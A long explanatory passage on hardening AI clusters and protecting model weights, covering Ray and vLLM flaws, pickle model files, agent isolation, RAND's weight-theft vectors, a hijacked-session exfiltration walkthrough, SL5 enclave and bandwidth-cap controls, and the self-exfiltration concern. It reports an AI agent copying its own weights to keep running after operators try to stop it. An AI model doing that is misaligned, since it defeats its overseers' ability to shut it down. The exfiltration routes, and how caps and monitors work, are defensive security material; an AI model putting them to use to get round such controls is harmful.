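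Because of the dispute, an operator could install every update and still be exposed. There was no patch, so scanners had no fixed version to look for, and some scanning tools left out the disputed entry.

In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been targeting exposed Ray clusters since at least September 2023, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. The attackers had used the machines to mine cryptocurrency and could reach passwords and cloud credentials stored on them. In November 2025, Oligo described a second campaign, in which infected clusters searched for other clusters to attack. By then it counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the public internet, but the number of clusters that attackers took over is less certain.

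An ordinary firewall rule would have kept most of these attackers out. SP 800-53's SC-7(5) calls for blocking all network traffic except what the organisation has approved, and the RHEL 9 STIG requires a host firewall that works this way. On Kubernetes, a network policy can do the same for Ray's pods. The operator then opens the job service only to a login node or an authenticated proxy. A node may pass a compliance scan because of its default firewall policy, even if an administrator has opened Ray's port to everyone.

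The firewall doesn't stop a colleague or an intruder who is already on the permitted network. Ray 2.52.0, from late 2025, added token authentication but left it off by default. Even with authentication on, projects that shouldn't see each other's data need separate Ray clusters, because users of one cluster can run code on the same machines.

### Model files that run code

Many older model files use pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call functions. Someone can therefore hide a command in a model file, and the command runs with the permissions of whoever loads the file.

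The operating-system rules do little to stop malicious pickle files. An allow-list permits them because Python, an approved program, opens them as data. The `noexec` option has no effect because the kernel never runs the file as a program. Malware scanners can detect some known tricks, but legitimate pickle files can call functions too, so the dangerous files are hard to distinguish.

PyTorch's developers have reduced the risk by limiting what a file can do. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loading function accepts only a restricted set of objects by default. The restriction was previously optional, but a vulnerability in version 2.5.1 and earlier (CVE-2025-32434) let a malicious file bypass it, so operators who had turned it on still needed to update.

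Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, removes the instructions altogether. A file has three parts:

1. Eight bytes give the length of the header.
2. The header lists each block of weights by name, number type, shape and position in the file.
3. The rest of the file holds the numbers themselves.

A program that loads the file only has to copy numbers into memory. Requiring this format is a much better rule than trying to detect malicious pickle files, because an administrator can check a file's format before the model enters the registry.

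The format covers only the weights, though. A downloaded model often comes with Python code, which some loading tools run if the user sets an option such as `trust_remote_code`. Other data in the package can also be dangerous if a program runs it as code. In 2024, researchers found that `llama-cpp-python`, a popular tool for running models, could execute code hidden in a model's chat template, which formats conversations for the model (CVE-2024-34359).

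A cluster operator could write the missing rule. Its check would list the files in the registry and report a finding for any pickle file or unreviewed program code. Its fix would be to convert the weights to Safetensors in a container with no network access or stored credentials, then record the new file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. GPU nodes would load only files whose hashes match the recorded ones. A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the file since the conversion, but not that the model behaves well.

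Training checkpoints need an exception to a ban on pickle files, or more work to comply with it. They often include the training program's state as well as the weights, and older code may save all of it with pickle. An operator can accept pickled checkpoints from the cluster's own jobs and refuse them from outside, but an attacker who compromises one user's account could still plant a checkpoint for another user to load.

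### A flaw in vLLM

Inference servers also load data from the people who use them. In November 2025, vLLM's developers disclosed CVE-2025-62164, a flaw that affected versions from 0.10.2 and was fixed in 0.11.1. Users could send a prompt as a block of numbers instead of text, and vLLM passed it to PyTorch's loading function. A newer version of PyTorch had stopped checking one kind of block by default, so a malformed request could make the server write outside its intended memory. This could crash the server and possibly let the sender run code.

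Checking the nodes against a Linux or Kubernetes STIG would not have revealed this. As with the flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, the operator needed an inventory of the AI software on each node and a deadline for updating it.

The general requirements would still have reduced the danger. Authentication limits the attack to people with access, which helps a lot on an internal server but much less on a public one with millions of accounts. Least privilege keeps an intruder away from the host and other models, but not from the model the server is running, because the server must be able to read that model's weights. Blocking the server's outgoing connections is therefore worthwhile, since most inference servers only need to answer requests.

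Operators can also turn off features that nobody uses. Few customers need to send prompts as blocks of numbers, and a proxy can reject such requests before they reach vLLM.

### Agents as users of the cluster

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model produces a command as text, a program runs it, and the model receives the output and produces the next command. The operating system treats all of this as activity by whichever account the program uses.

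An agent's account differs from both a service account and a researcher's account. A database's service account does much the same thing every day, so an administrator can list what it needs. An agent writes new commands all the time, as a researcher does, but it can work through the night and an operator can start hundreds of copies at once. Outsiders can also influence an agent by putting instructions in a web page or file that it reads, which the model may act on.

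DISA's general guide already uses the term "nonperson entity" for programs and other users that aren't people. Some of its rules work well for agents, but others make sense only for people.

| DISA's rule | Use for an agent |
|---|---|
| Identify each user, or process acting for a user, individually (CAT I) | Useful: each run gets its own identity, linked to the person who started it |
| Issue tokens that expire, work for one service and can be revoked | Useful: the token can expire when the task ends |
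| Require multifactor authentication (CAT I) | Works only for the person who starts the agent |
| Lock an account after three failed logins in 15 minutes | Of little use if the agent already has a valid token |
| Stop accepting stored login data after 12 hours | Too slow: an agent can run thousands of commands in that time |
| Disable temporary accounts after 72 hours | Too slow for a task that lasts an hour |
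| Disable accounts after 35 days without use | Far too slow |

The first rule, a separate identity for each agent, is the most important and the easiest to break. A hundred agents that share a researcher's account cause the same loss of accountability as a shared root login. Separate identities also let an operator stop one agent without locking out the researcher.

The Kubernetes rules on pods and secrets apply to agents unchanged. Keeping passwords out of environment variables matters more than usual, because an agent with a command line can print every variable in its container. The agent can use any credential it can read, even one the task doesn't call for.

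Outgoing network access needs the most care. Blocking all connections by default suits an agent that works on local files, but many tasks need software packages or documentation. The operator can copy those to a server inside the cluster, so the agent needs no route to the internet to get them. If a task needs an outside service, the operator can permit that one address through a proxy that logs each request. The permitted service becomes part of the security boundary, because an agent may be able to reach other systems through it.

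Written instructions can't replace these limits. Telling a model to stay inside a test environment may work, but an enforced limit works regardless of what the model understood. Staff may also tell the model that it has no internet access when the network allows it. The model could then mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise and would have no reason to hold back.

A compliance scan of the host might miss that mistake, since the error may be in one test's network policy. The operator can check by starting the agent's container without the agent and trying to reach an outside address, the cluster's control plane and the management network. All three attempts should fail. The check takes seconds, so a script can repeat it before every run and start the agent only if every connection fails.

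## How weights can be stolen from a compliant cluster

Weights can be stolen from a cluster that passes every rule in its baselines, because many ways of stealing them don't depend on a bad setting. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research institute RAND, is the source of the usual vocabulary for these thefts. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, and defines five classes of attacker with five matching security levels.

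RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. It listed an attack vector if there was evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. The list covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, so it leaves out attacks such as planting false training data.

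### Attackers and security levels

RAND ranks attackers by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. The budgets are upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | SL2 |
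| OC3 | Ten experienced people, several months; or one insider | $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people, a year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5 |

A system at a given level can probably defeat most attackers in the matching class. RAND is more cautious about SL5 and said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. An insider has much less money and skill than a criminal group but starts with access. RAND puts them in the same class because defending against them takes a similar investment.

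The experts also scored each vector for each class. A score of 1 means that one operation has at most a 20% chance of succeeding against an average technology company with only basic security, and a 5 means more than 80%. A successful operation may be only one step towards the weights. Of the 38 vectors, 13 give OC3 a better than 60% chance of success, and another nine are unlikely to work for anyone below a state (RAND counts eight in its text, but its table shows nine). The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about states, so small differences between scores mean little.

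### What hardening does to each vector

RAND doesn't compare its vectors with the STIGs or the CIS Benchmarks. The effects below are a judgement based on what those baselines require.

| Route to the weights | Vectors | Effect of hardening | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed software, including AI software | 6 | Blocks some, slows others | Patches close known holes, but not unknown ones, and AI software has no baseline |
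| Stolen credentials | 4 | Blocks simple guessing, slows other theft, records logins | Login rules stop helping once the attacker has a working session |
| Weaknesses in the access-control system | 4 | Slows | FIPS mode rules out weak algorithms, but approved products can have flaws or backdoors |
| Configuration mistakes, extra copies and weaker ways to log in | 3 | Blocks some | Scans find bad settings but not forgotten copies of the weights |
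| Supply chain | 4 | Blocks some | Signature checks reject altered packages but accept a malicious update that the vendor signed |
| Wiretaps and access to isolated networks | 2 | Blocks some | Encryption protects ordinary connections, but often not the fabric |
| Physical access | 7 | Slows some | Disk encryption protects a stolen drive, but settings can't stop a break-in |
| Side channels | 1 | Slows some | Processor mitigations reduce leaks between programs, but not sound or radio signals |
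| Insiders and pressure on staff or the company | 5 | Records some actions | The person already has permission |
| Queries to the model | 2 | Does not touch | The attacker uses the service in the normal way |

Hardening has its clearest effect on unpatched software. According to RAND, the SamSam ransomware of 2015 to 2018 used flaws that had been public since 2010 to 2012. Current patches would have closed those holes, but they don't protect against a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. RAND cites a median of five years between an exploit developer finding such a flaw and someone else detecting it. A hardened node runs fewer services, so attackers have fewer places to look for zero-days.

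Supply-chain attacks can take advantage of good patching. In the SolarWinds attack, which affected Microsoft, Intel and several US government departments, the malicious code arrived in the vendor's signed updates, so an administrator who installed updates promptly would have received it sooner.

Forgotten copies of weights are a particular problem for AI companies. A checkpoint left over from training or a researcher's temporary copy may sit on a server that the security team doesn't associate with weights. That server can pass every rule because baseline checks can't distinguish a weight file from any other large file. RAND scores extra copies of sensitive data at 3 for criminal groups and insiders and 5 for both classes of state attacker.

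Side channels such as power use or radio emissions carry data slowly, so many experts consider a full set of weights too large to steal this way. A password or the key that decrypts the weights is small enough. In January 2024, researchers disclosed a more direct leak in AI hardware, called LeftoverLocals, which let one program read data another had left in a GPU's memory. The Linux baselines have no setting for that memory.

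Physical attacks can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of the computer it is plugged into. The STIGs for RHEL restrict USB devices, which helps protect the servers but not a visitor's or contractor's laptop.

### Ordinary hardening in RAND's levels

Most of the hardening RAND recommends appears at SL1 and SL2. SL1 includes software updates, least privilege, good passwords, multifactor authentication, screen locks, access logs and limits on shared accounts. SL2 adds disk encryption, encrypted network connections by default, stricter password enforcement, monitoring of configuration changes and, where possible, disabling guest accounts. Nearly all of these measures resemble STIG requirements.

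Each higher level includes everything below it and adds fewer ordinary hardening measures. At SL3, an operator frequently compares machines with an approved "gold image" and enforces security policies through code instead of relying on staff to follow them. At SL4, which is meant for defence against intelligence agencies, RAND adds strict allow-listing and compliance with FedRAMP's High requirements. DISA, by contrast, requires an allow-list on any RHEL 10 machine. SL5 mainly adds isolation, inspection and custom hardware.

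A perfect scan doesn't prove that a company has reached SL2, which also requires outside security reviews, staff training, guarded data centres and qualified security staff who are always available. The company must also keep track of every copy of its weights and store them only on servers. Even a company that meets all these requirements has no assurance against theft by its own employees, because RAND leaves insiders out of SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

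RAND describes the levels as a rough guide for security teams, whose own judgement should come first, and warns against using the levels as a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain. Their opinions on the top levels ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop everybody to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

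### An attacker with a valid session

Suppose every machine in a cluster passes every rule. A researcher has permission to read the weights because she adapts the model to new tasks. An attacker has put malware on her laptop and can type commands into the session she has already opened on the cluster's login node.

This is a realistic starting point. In the LastPass breach, attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer to record the employee's password, then used it to reach the company's sensitive data. A patch had been available for more than two years, but the company didn't control the computer. RAND also describes a phishing service, rented out for $400 a month, that gets past multifactor authentication.

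**Login.** The researcher has already logged in under her own name, with a second factor and over an encrypted connection, as the baseline requires, so the attacker doesn't have to. Nobody enters a wrong password, so the account doesn't lock, and the session doesn't time out while the attacker keeps typing. The log shows the researcher's name, her usual laptop and a normal time of day.

**File access.** The attacker tries to open the weight file under the researcher's identity. The kernel allows this because the file's permissions give her access. SELinux also allows it, since its policy has to let her own programs read the same file. Disk encryption doesn't prevent the read either, because it doesn't block authorised users.

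The attacker's read may not appear in the audit log, because the STIGs' rules record only refused attempts to open a file. An operator can also log every successful read of a weight file, but the researcher's normal jobs create the same entries, so someone would have to notice that this read didn't belong to any job she was running.

**Outbound transfer.** The attacker copies the file to an outside server over SSH. RHEL's standard firewall mainly filters incoming connections and allows outgoing ones unless an administrator adds rules to block them. The connection uses the encryption that the baseline requires, so a network monitoring device can record the data's destination and volume but can't identify it as weights.

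The volume is the best clue. At one gigabit per second, a 140-gigabyte model takes about 19 minutes to leave:

140 × 8 ÷ 1 = 1,120 seconds

A two-terabyte model takes nearly four and a half hours to transfer at the same speed. That is long enough for someone to respond to an alarm, which is why RAND treats the size of the largest models as an advantage for defenders. Limits on outgoing bandwidth are among the controls designed specifically for weights, but the Linux and Kubernetes baselines don't appear to include a rule on how much data an account may send.

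The machine behaved as configured at each step, and a scan during the theft would still give the cluster a perfect score. A baseline sets which accounts may read a file, along with the rest of the system's configuration, but it can't determine whether a particular read by one of those accounts is legitimate. That depends on who is using the account and what they intend to do with the data.

Some settings do make the attack harder. If the researcher worked in a Kubernetes pod with a network policy that blocked outgoing connections, the attacker would have to move the file to another machine first. Strict permissions also reduce the number of people whose sessions are worth stealing. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how far to restrict access. Some said that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary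 or impractical.

A dishonest researcher could carry out the same theft without malware, using the same permissions and leaving the same traces. RAND gives bribery and extortion a score of 4 for OC3, and notes that recruiters rarely reveal whom they work for. For example, a recruiter may approach a researcher who wants AI companies to be more open and claim to want the same thing. An AI agent running under the researcher's account would also have her permissions.

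RAND's main recommendation at SL3 is to stop giving people direct access to the weight files. Researchers would run or adapt the model through a program that makes copying the weights difficult. Staff and software would also monitor that use for unusual behaviour. An attacker with a stolen session could then take far less, though the program would become a target.

### Copying a model through its answers

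An attacker may be able to copy a model without entering the cluster. Companies sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send questions and receive answers. RAND lists two ways to copy a model through this interface.

In **model extraction**, an attacker tries to recover the weights themselves. Each answer a model gives contains a little information about its weights, so an attacker who asks enough carefully chosen questions can calculate some of the weights. RAND cites a 2024 experiment in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used ordinary API access to recover the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models. These matrices are only the part of a model that links pieces of text to the numbers the model works with. The experts' views on stealing a whole model this way ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

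**Model distillation** copies a model's behaviour rather than its weights. The attacker collects many of the model's answers to questions and trains a second model to imitate them. The second model has different weights and may be weaker, but the attacker avoids much of the cost of developing the original.

Server hardening, such as stricter password rules or a newer kernel, has almost no effect on either method. The attacker uses a customer account to send correctly formatted requests and receives the answers that the company sells, without opening a weight file or gaining extra privileges.

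The defences are in the service that handles the requests. RAND's SL3 limits how many answers each set of credentials can obtain and includes monitoring for suspicious queries. Both are hard to tune because a large business customer may send more queries than a thief. An attacker can also spread queries over many accounts.

Hardening can still protect those limits from tampering. RAND describes an attacker who steals an employee's credentials and uses them to reset the counter that restricts a customer's queries. The baseline's login rules would make that harder, but they wouldn't help against a customer who stays below the limit.

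For state attackers, RAND scores both methods 2 at OC4 and 3 at OC5, lower than it scores most other vectors. These scores are among the less certain, because RAND marked both methods as likely to change very rapidly and most of its experts agreed that nobody could assess AI-specific attacks with much confidence.

A rival can also shorten the work by stealing a company's methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Such techniques have halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a stolen one can be very valuable. A useful technique may be short enough to explain in a conversation, and it exists in code, documents and people's memories. The experts consulted for the paper considered leaks through people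 and poor procedures highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. Hardening the cluster protects only the knowledge stored there.

### How well laboratories protect weights now

No leading AI company appears to publish an independent audit of its weight security against RAND's levels. The public evidence is the companies' own policies and a few outside estimates, most of it from 2025.

The policies describe what a company intends to do once its models reach certain capabilities. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, compares two of them with the security levels. Nevo says Google DeepMind planned SL2, which isn't meant to stop criminal groups or insiders, for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. By Nevo's reading, OpenAI didn't commit to any specific security measure, even for models that make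 biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These are minimum promises, so actual protection could be better, and the companies may have changed their policies since.

The most specific outside estimate comes from a May 2025 talk. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, judged that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few very advanced ones might have started on SL4 and some were much further behind. Thiergart helps lead a group of about 40 people who want to make SL5 available to US laboratories, which gives her industry contacts but also a reason to stress how much work remains. She called this her own estimate and said that companies don't publish this information.

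The estimate may be generous for some companies. Thiergart said in the talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. RAND's SL2 allows weights only on servers, so a company that permits laptop copies hasn't fully met SL2, however well its servers score on a compliance scan.

The more recent evidence is less direct. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about the protection of techniques, say only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. Together, these sources suggest that basic hardening is common at the leading companies and that protection against insiders is incomplete. They don't support a firm ranking of companies, and the field can change a lot in a year.

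### The argument for baselines first

An administrator could object that focusing on spies and stolen sessions is a distraction, because most real intrusions exploit basic weaknesses. RAND's own examples strongly support this argument. Google Cloud found that weak passwords accounted for nearly half of the security incidents on its customers' accounts. Hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, left Kubernetes control pages open to the internet without a password. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, obtained sensitive information from Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung through phishing and similar tricks.

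RAND's scores also support hardening. For an amateur with a budget of $1,000, the highest score is a 40% to 60% chance of progress, and only three attack vectors receive it: unpatched software, tricking employees, and credentials left where others can find them. A company that prepares for intelligence agencies but ignores these vectors could lose its weights to an amateur. Hardening directly addresses unpatched software and helps with the other two.

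But simple attacks are overrepresented in counts of known attacks. Clumsy attackers get caught more often, and many of RAND's national-security experts said that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states. General breach statistics also include many attackers who take whatever is easiest to reach, whereas someone who wants one company's weights will keep looking for a way in after the first few attempts fail.

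The few known leaks of leading models also fit the argument poorly. RAND counts one clear case and arguably a second, citing sources about models from Meta and Mistral. Meta had given its model to approved researchers before a copy appeared online in 2023. Mistral's chief executive blamed the 2024 leak on an employee of an early customer. In both cases, the weights had already left the developer's servers with its permission, so no setting on those servers would have prevented the leak. Two cases are too few to show what is typical, but both are closer to misuse of a valid session than to an attack on an unpatched server.

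The objection is therefore right that the baseline work should come first, but more work is needed after it. RAND recommends putting mature versions of one level's controls in place before spending heavily on the next, since costs rise steeply. The exception is companies that need several levels within a few years, which RAND says should start early on measures that take a long time to build. Some useful steps can also be taken during the baseline work, such as finding every copy of the weights and removing unnecessary read permissions.

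## Controls written to protect weights

RAND's controls for model weights include the two usual protections for a weight file, encryption and role-based permissions. Neither stops an attacker who has taken over a researcher's session, because the researcher has permission to read the decrypted file. To stop that attacker, a company has to assume that some valid accounts are already compromised.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI companies, has drafted controls on that assumption. The controls, published in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), are intended to meet SL5, the highest level on RAND's scale. Version 0.1 dates from March 2026, and the group does not appear to have released a later one. The group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months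 of deciding to.

The standard is a partial overlay on SP 800-53 that reprints NIST's text for each control and adds values and guidance. This version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues expect a company to apply most of the controls in existing high-security baselines as well, so ordinary hardening is still necessary. Later versions will build on Impact Level 6, which the online *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as the Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that handle secret information.

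### An enclave inside an isolated network

Under the standard, a company does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, one or more weight enclaves hold the "covered models", which have passed a capability threshold the company sets. Training, inference, fine-tuning and research into a model's internal workings take place in an enclave because they need direct access to the weights. Other work, including work with less capable models, stays outside the enclave.

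The two areas have different rules on software. NIST's overlay for supercomputers relaxes the allow-listing control, CM-7(5), wherever researchers work, and the TOSS STIG omits it for the whole machine. The standard applies it in full in a weight enclave. Every program there must pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature before it runs, and nobody may use a notebook or any other interactive coding tool.

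Outside the enclave, researchers and AI agents can run code that humans have not fully reviewed. Agents' experiments run on confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges. A covered model in the enclave can therefore write an experiment, send the text across the boundary and get the result back without the new code running next to the weights.

This handles the allow-listing problem better than dropping the rule, because researchers can keep compiling new programs as long as they run them away from the weights. It is harder on researchers whose experiments need the weights. Someone studying a model's internal workings, for example, may want to change the program after every result, and each change would need testing and signing.

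### Two people for one action

AC-3(2) requires two authorised people to approve certain actions, and NIST lets each organisation choose which ones. Thiergart and colleagues recommend focusing on operations that involve covered models or the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

Technology has to enforce the rule, since an attacker can ignore a written policy. One method is split knowledge, in which each person holds part of a cryptographic key and neither part works alone. Then neither a dishonest researcher nor an attacker who controls a researcher's laptop can export a weight file without deceiving or compromising a custodian.

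Two people can still collude, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to make that harder. A busy custodian may approve requests without reading them. The control works best when requests are rare, which is another reason to let most research happen without direct access to the weights.

### Accelerators that don't trust their server

On an ordinary GPU node, anyone with root can read the weights in the server's memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by keeping data encrypted or isolated from the host while a chip works on it. The standard asks for a strong form, in which the accelerator protects the weights even if an intruder controls the server around it:

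1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the accelerator. The host can't read it.
2. When the accelerator starts, it accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and it records a measurement of what it loaded.
3. The accelerator signs the measurement with its key. The system that supplies the weights checks the signature and compares the measurement with an approved one. This exchange is called remote attestation.
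4. If the check succeeds, the supplier sends the weights in encrypted form.
5. The accelerator blocks the host's access to the memory it will use, and only then decrypts the weights.
6. The accelerator runs signed code on them. It encrypts its output before it gives the host access again.

The order of steps 5 and 6 matters because a host that keeps access even a moment too long could copy the decrypted data. Four controls cover most of the process: IA-3 for identity and attestation, SC-28(3) for key storage, SC-49 for separation from the host, and SI-7(15) for signed code.

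A large model runs on many accelerators, so the links between them need protection too. Under IA-3 and SC-8(1), accelerators in an enclave authenticate each other before exchanging data, then encrypt everything they send, which NIST's overlay for supercomputers does not require. For traffic between buildings, the standard calls for two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.

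### What current chips can't do

No accelerator on sale appears to meet all of this. Thiergart and colleagues give the example of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which offers confidential computing but depends on a trusted execution environment in the host processor to isolate memory and check code. The rest of the server is not supposed to be able to read or alter this protected area. Someone who breaks that protection may get at the weights without finding a flaw in the GPU. The company using the GPUs also has to trust the host processor's maker as well as NVIDIA.

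Physical attacks are the other gap, because vendors of commercial chips exclude them from the threats they promise to resist. A company that rents accelerators in someone else's building therefore has no vendor guarantee against physical attacks by the building owner's staff. To address this gap, the standard calls for shielded racks and chips that detect tampering and may erase their secrets in response.

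Even if only signed code can run, an intruder who controls the host might arrange approved operations in an order nobody intended, so that together they carry data out. The standard calls this a composition attack, and current products have no mechanism to prevent it. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, has the accelerator's firmware check the sequence of tasks and doesn't trust the host processor. Another approach is to combine many small operations into a few large ones, which engineers then verify. This needs no help from the chip maker but makes the company's own software more complicated.

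Features like these must be in the chip's design before manufacture, so a laboratory must ask for them years ahead. Under the standard, the buyer tests a sample of the chips when they arrive by trying to read protected memory from the host and to load unsigned firmware, both of which should fail. This test is the part of the standard most like the check in a STIG rule.

TS 104 033, a standard from the European standards body ETSI, covers some of the same topics. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), it combines familiar hardening rules, such as a ban on remote access to root accounts, with decryption tied to particular hardware and isolation between users of a shared accelerator. Help Net Security's list of core services does not include a limit on outgoing data.

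### A cap on outgoing data

The standard's most distinctive control, its version of SC-7(10) on preventing exfiltration, uses hardware at the edge of each weight enclave to limit how fast data can leave. The limit has to be physical because an intruder with enough privileges could change a limit set in software. It works even if every alarm fails, since it doesn't depend on identifying the weights.

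The time to copy a model out follows from its size and the speed of the link:

time in seconds = 8 × parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ bits per second

The 8 converts bytes to bits. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes 800 seconds at 10 gigabits per second:

8 × 1,000,000,000,000 × 1 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800

Transferring the same model at one megabit per second takes about 93 days. The table shows how this time changes with the number of bytes per parameter.

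| Bytes per parameter | 10 Gbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 minutes | 44 hours | 185 days |
| 1 | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 0.5 | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 46 days |

These times are for a thief who uses the whole link, but legitimate traffic shares it, so filling it will interrupt everyone's work. A thief who uses only 1% of the one-megabit link to avoid notice would need about 25 years to copy the one-byte version.

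However, the cap limits only the rate of transfer, not the total. A link running at one megabit per second carries almost four terabytes in a year. Thiergart and colleagues therefore add tracking of how much data has left, and monitoring for unusual traffic and for messages hidden in ordinary output. They leave the cap's value as an open question that depends on the size of the model and the attackers the company expects.

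### When the output is as large as the weights

The cap can work only if the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave the enclave. The standard states this assumption and requires other controls where the assumption does not hold.

For text, one megabit per second is a fair amount. It carries 125,000 bytes, or roughly 31,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model produces) at four bytes each. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, the link can serve about 600 users at once, which might be enough for an internal research group. A public service with a million simultaneous users would need 1.6 gigabits per second by the same arithmetic:

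1,000,000 × 50 × 4 × 8 = 1,600,000,000

At that speed, an attacker could copy out the trillion-parameter model in about 83 minutes. The assumption therefore suits a laboratory that mainly uses its best model internally much better than a company that sells its best model to the public. The standard's primary use case is a company close to automating its own AI research.

Companies can reduce the amount of data that legitimately leaves the enclave. The standard suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them out, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. A covered model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, while a less capable model outside does the detailed programming.

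A thief can shrink the weights to copy them faster. Engineers often store models at half a byte per parameter to save memory, and a copy that size takes half as long to transfer as the one-byte version. A thief can shrink the weights further than a company serving customers can, by accepting a file that takes days to unpack or a copy that needs more training to recover its quality. If a thief could make the one-byte version ten times smaller, copying it would take about nine days instead of 93. An operator should therefore calculate the cap from the smallest copy that would still be useful, rather than from the size of the file on disk.

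Some secrets are too small for a bandwidth cap to protect. Thiergart pointed out in her 2025 talk that a valuable training technique may be only a couple of lines of code, and even a 10-kilobyte file crosses a one-megabit-per-second link in less than a tenth of a second. The cap also does little against distillation, which requires only the model's ordinary answers.

### What laboratories report

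Anthropic published one of the more detailed accounts of such controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is a level in Anthropic's own policy and is not the same as RAND's SL3. The company reported more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and allow-listing of programs on staff computers. It also described preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth. As in the SL5 standard, the reason is that weights are large, so limiting bandwidth slows their theft and gives defenders time to respond.

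Anthropic did not publish the limit, so outsiders can't do the calculation above for its models. Its ASL-3 security standard called for the same kinds of control as the SL5 document, but it left out state attackers and sophisticated insiders, whom the SL5 controls are meant to stop.

In June 2024, OpenAI said that access to stored weights in its research infrastructure needed approval from more than one person, and that the research environment could connect only to approved internet addresses. The address restriction limits where data can go but not how much can leave, so an attacker who can use an approved address can still send data out quickly.

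Neither company claimed to have accelerators that protect weights from their host machines. In May 2024, OpenAI had called for the industry to develop such hardware. This is consistent with the standard's description of the chips on sale in 2026.

The standard's acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but state that being listed doesn't necessarily imply endorsement. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports in a profile of one of the standard's authors that the team is building mock SL5 data centres with leading laboratories. This shows interest, but a mock data centre isn't evidence that any company protects its real weights this way.

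### Government overlays and defence rules

NIST is writing its own overlays for AI. The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* reports that NIST renamed it on 20 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their own language. The technical plan is the same. It has five use cases:

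- adapting and using a generative model, such as a chatbot
- using and fine-tuning a predictive model
- using a single agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for developers.

NIST says the overlays will address model weights, among other components, but an operator can't yet use them as a source of weight controls. The fifth use case is the most relevant to a company that trains its own models. However, the newest document listed for the project is a January outline for the second use case, predictive AI. In that outline, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the moderate baseline in place and asks for suggestions for other starting points.

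According to Mondaq, NIST's separate draft on AI data centres treats security as a duty shared by the data centre's operator, its tenants and the model owners, although most of the measures fall to the operator. A company that rents its cluster depends on the operator for a hardware cap or shielded racks, since only the operator can install them.

The government is now concerned about agents copying weights as well as theft by outsiders. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the practices single out copying weights as one way an agent might keep running after its operators try to stop it. The SL5 standard also treats a model that tries to copy itself as a kind of insider. It relies on the same enclave and bandwidth cap against such models as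 against people who try to steal weights, and leaves measures specific to the models for a later version.

Binding rules exist mainly for systems that the government buys or uses. A cloud provider that runs a model on secret military data has to meet Impact Level 6, whatever the model is. Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, and to apply the framework to contractors through its procurement rules. The act contains no technical settings, so contractors' obligations depend on the framework and the contract clauses based on it. Those clauses might not cover a laboratory's own training cluster if the cluster does no defence work.

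### Cost and delay

Nevo estimates that building full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the government own them. Nevo argues for public funding because a company that paid for them by itself would fall behind competitors that didn't, and because other people would bear much of the harm from a theft.

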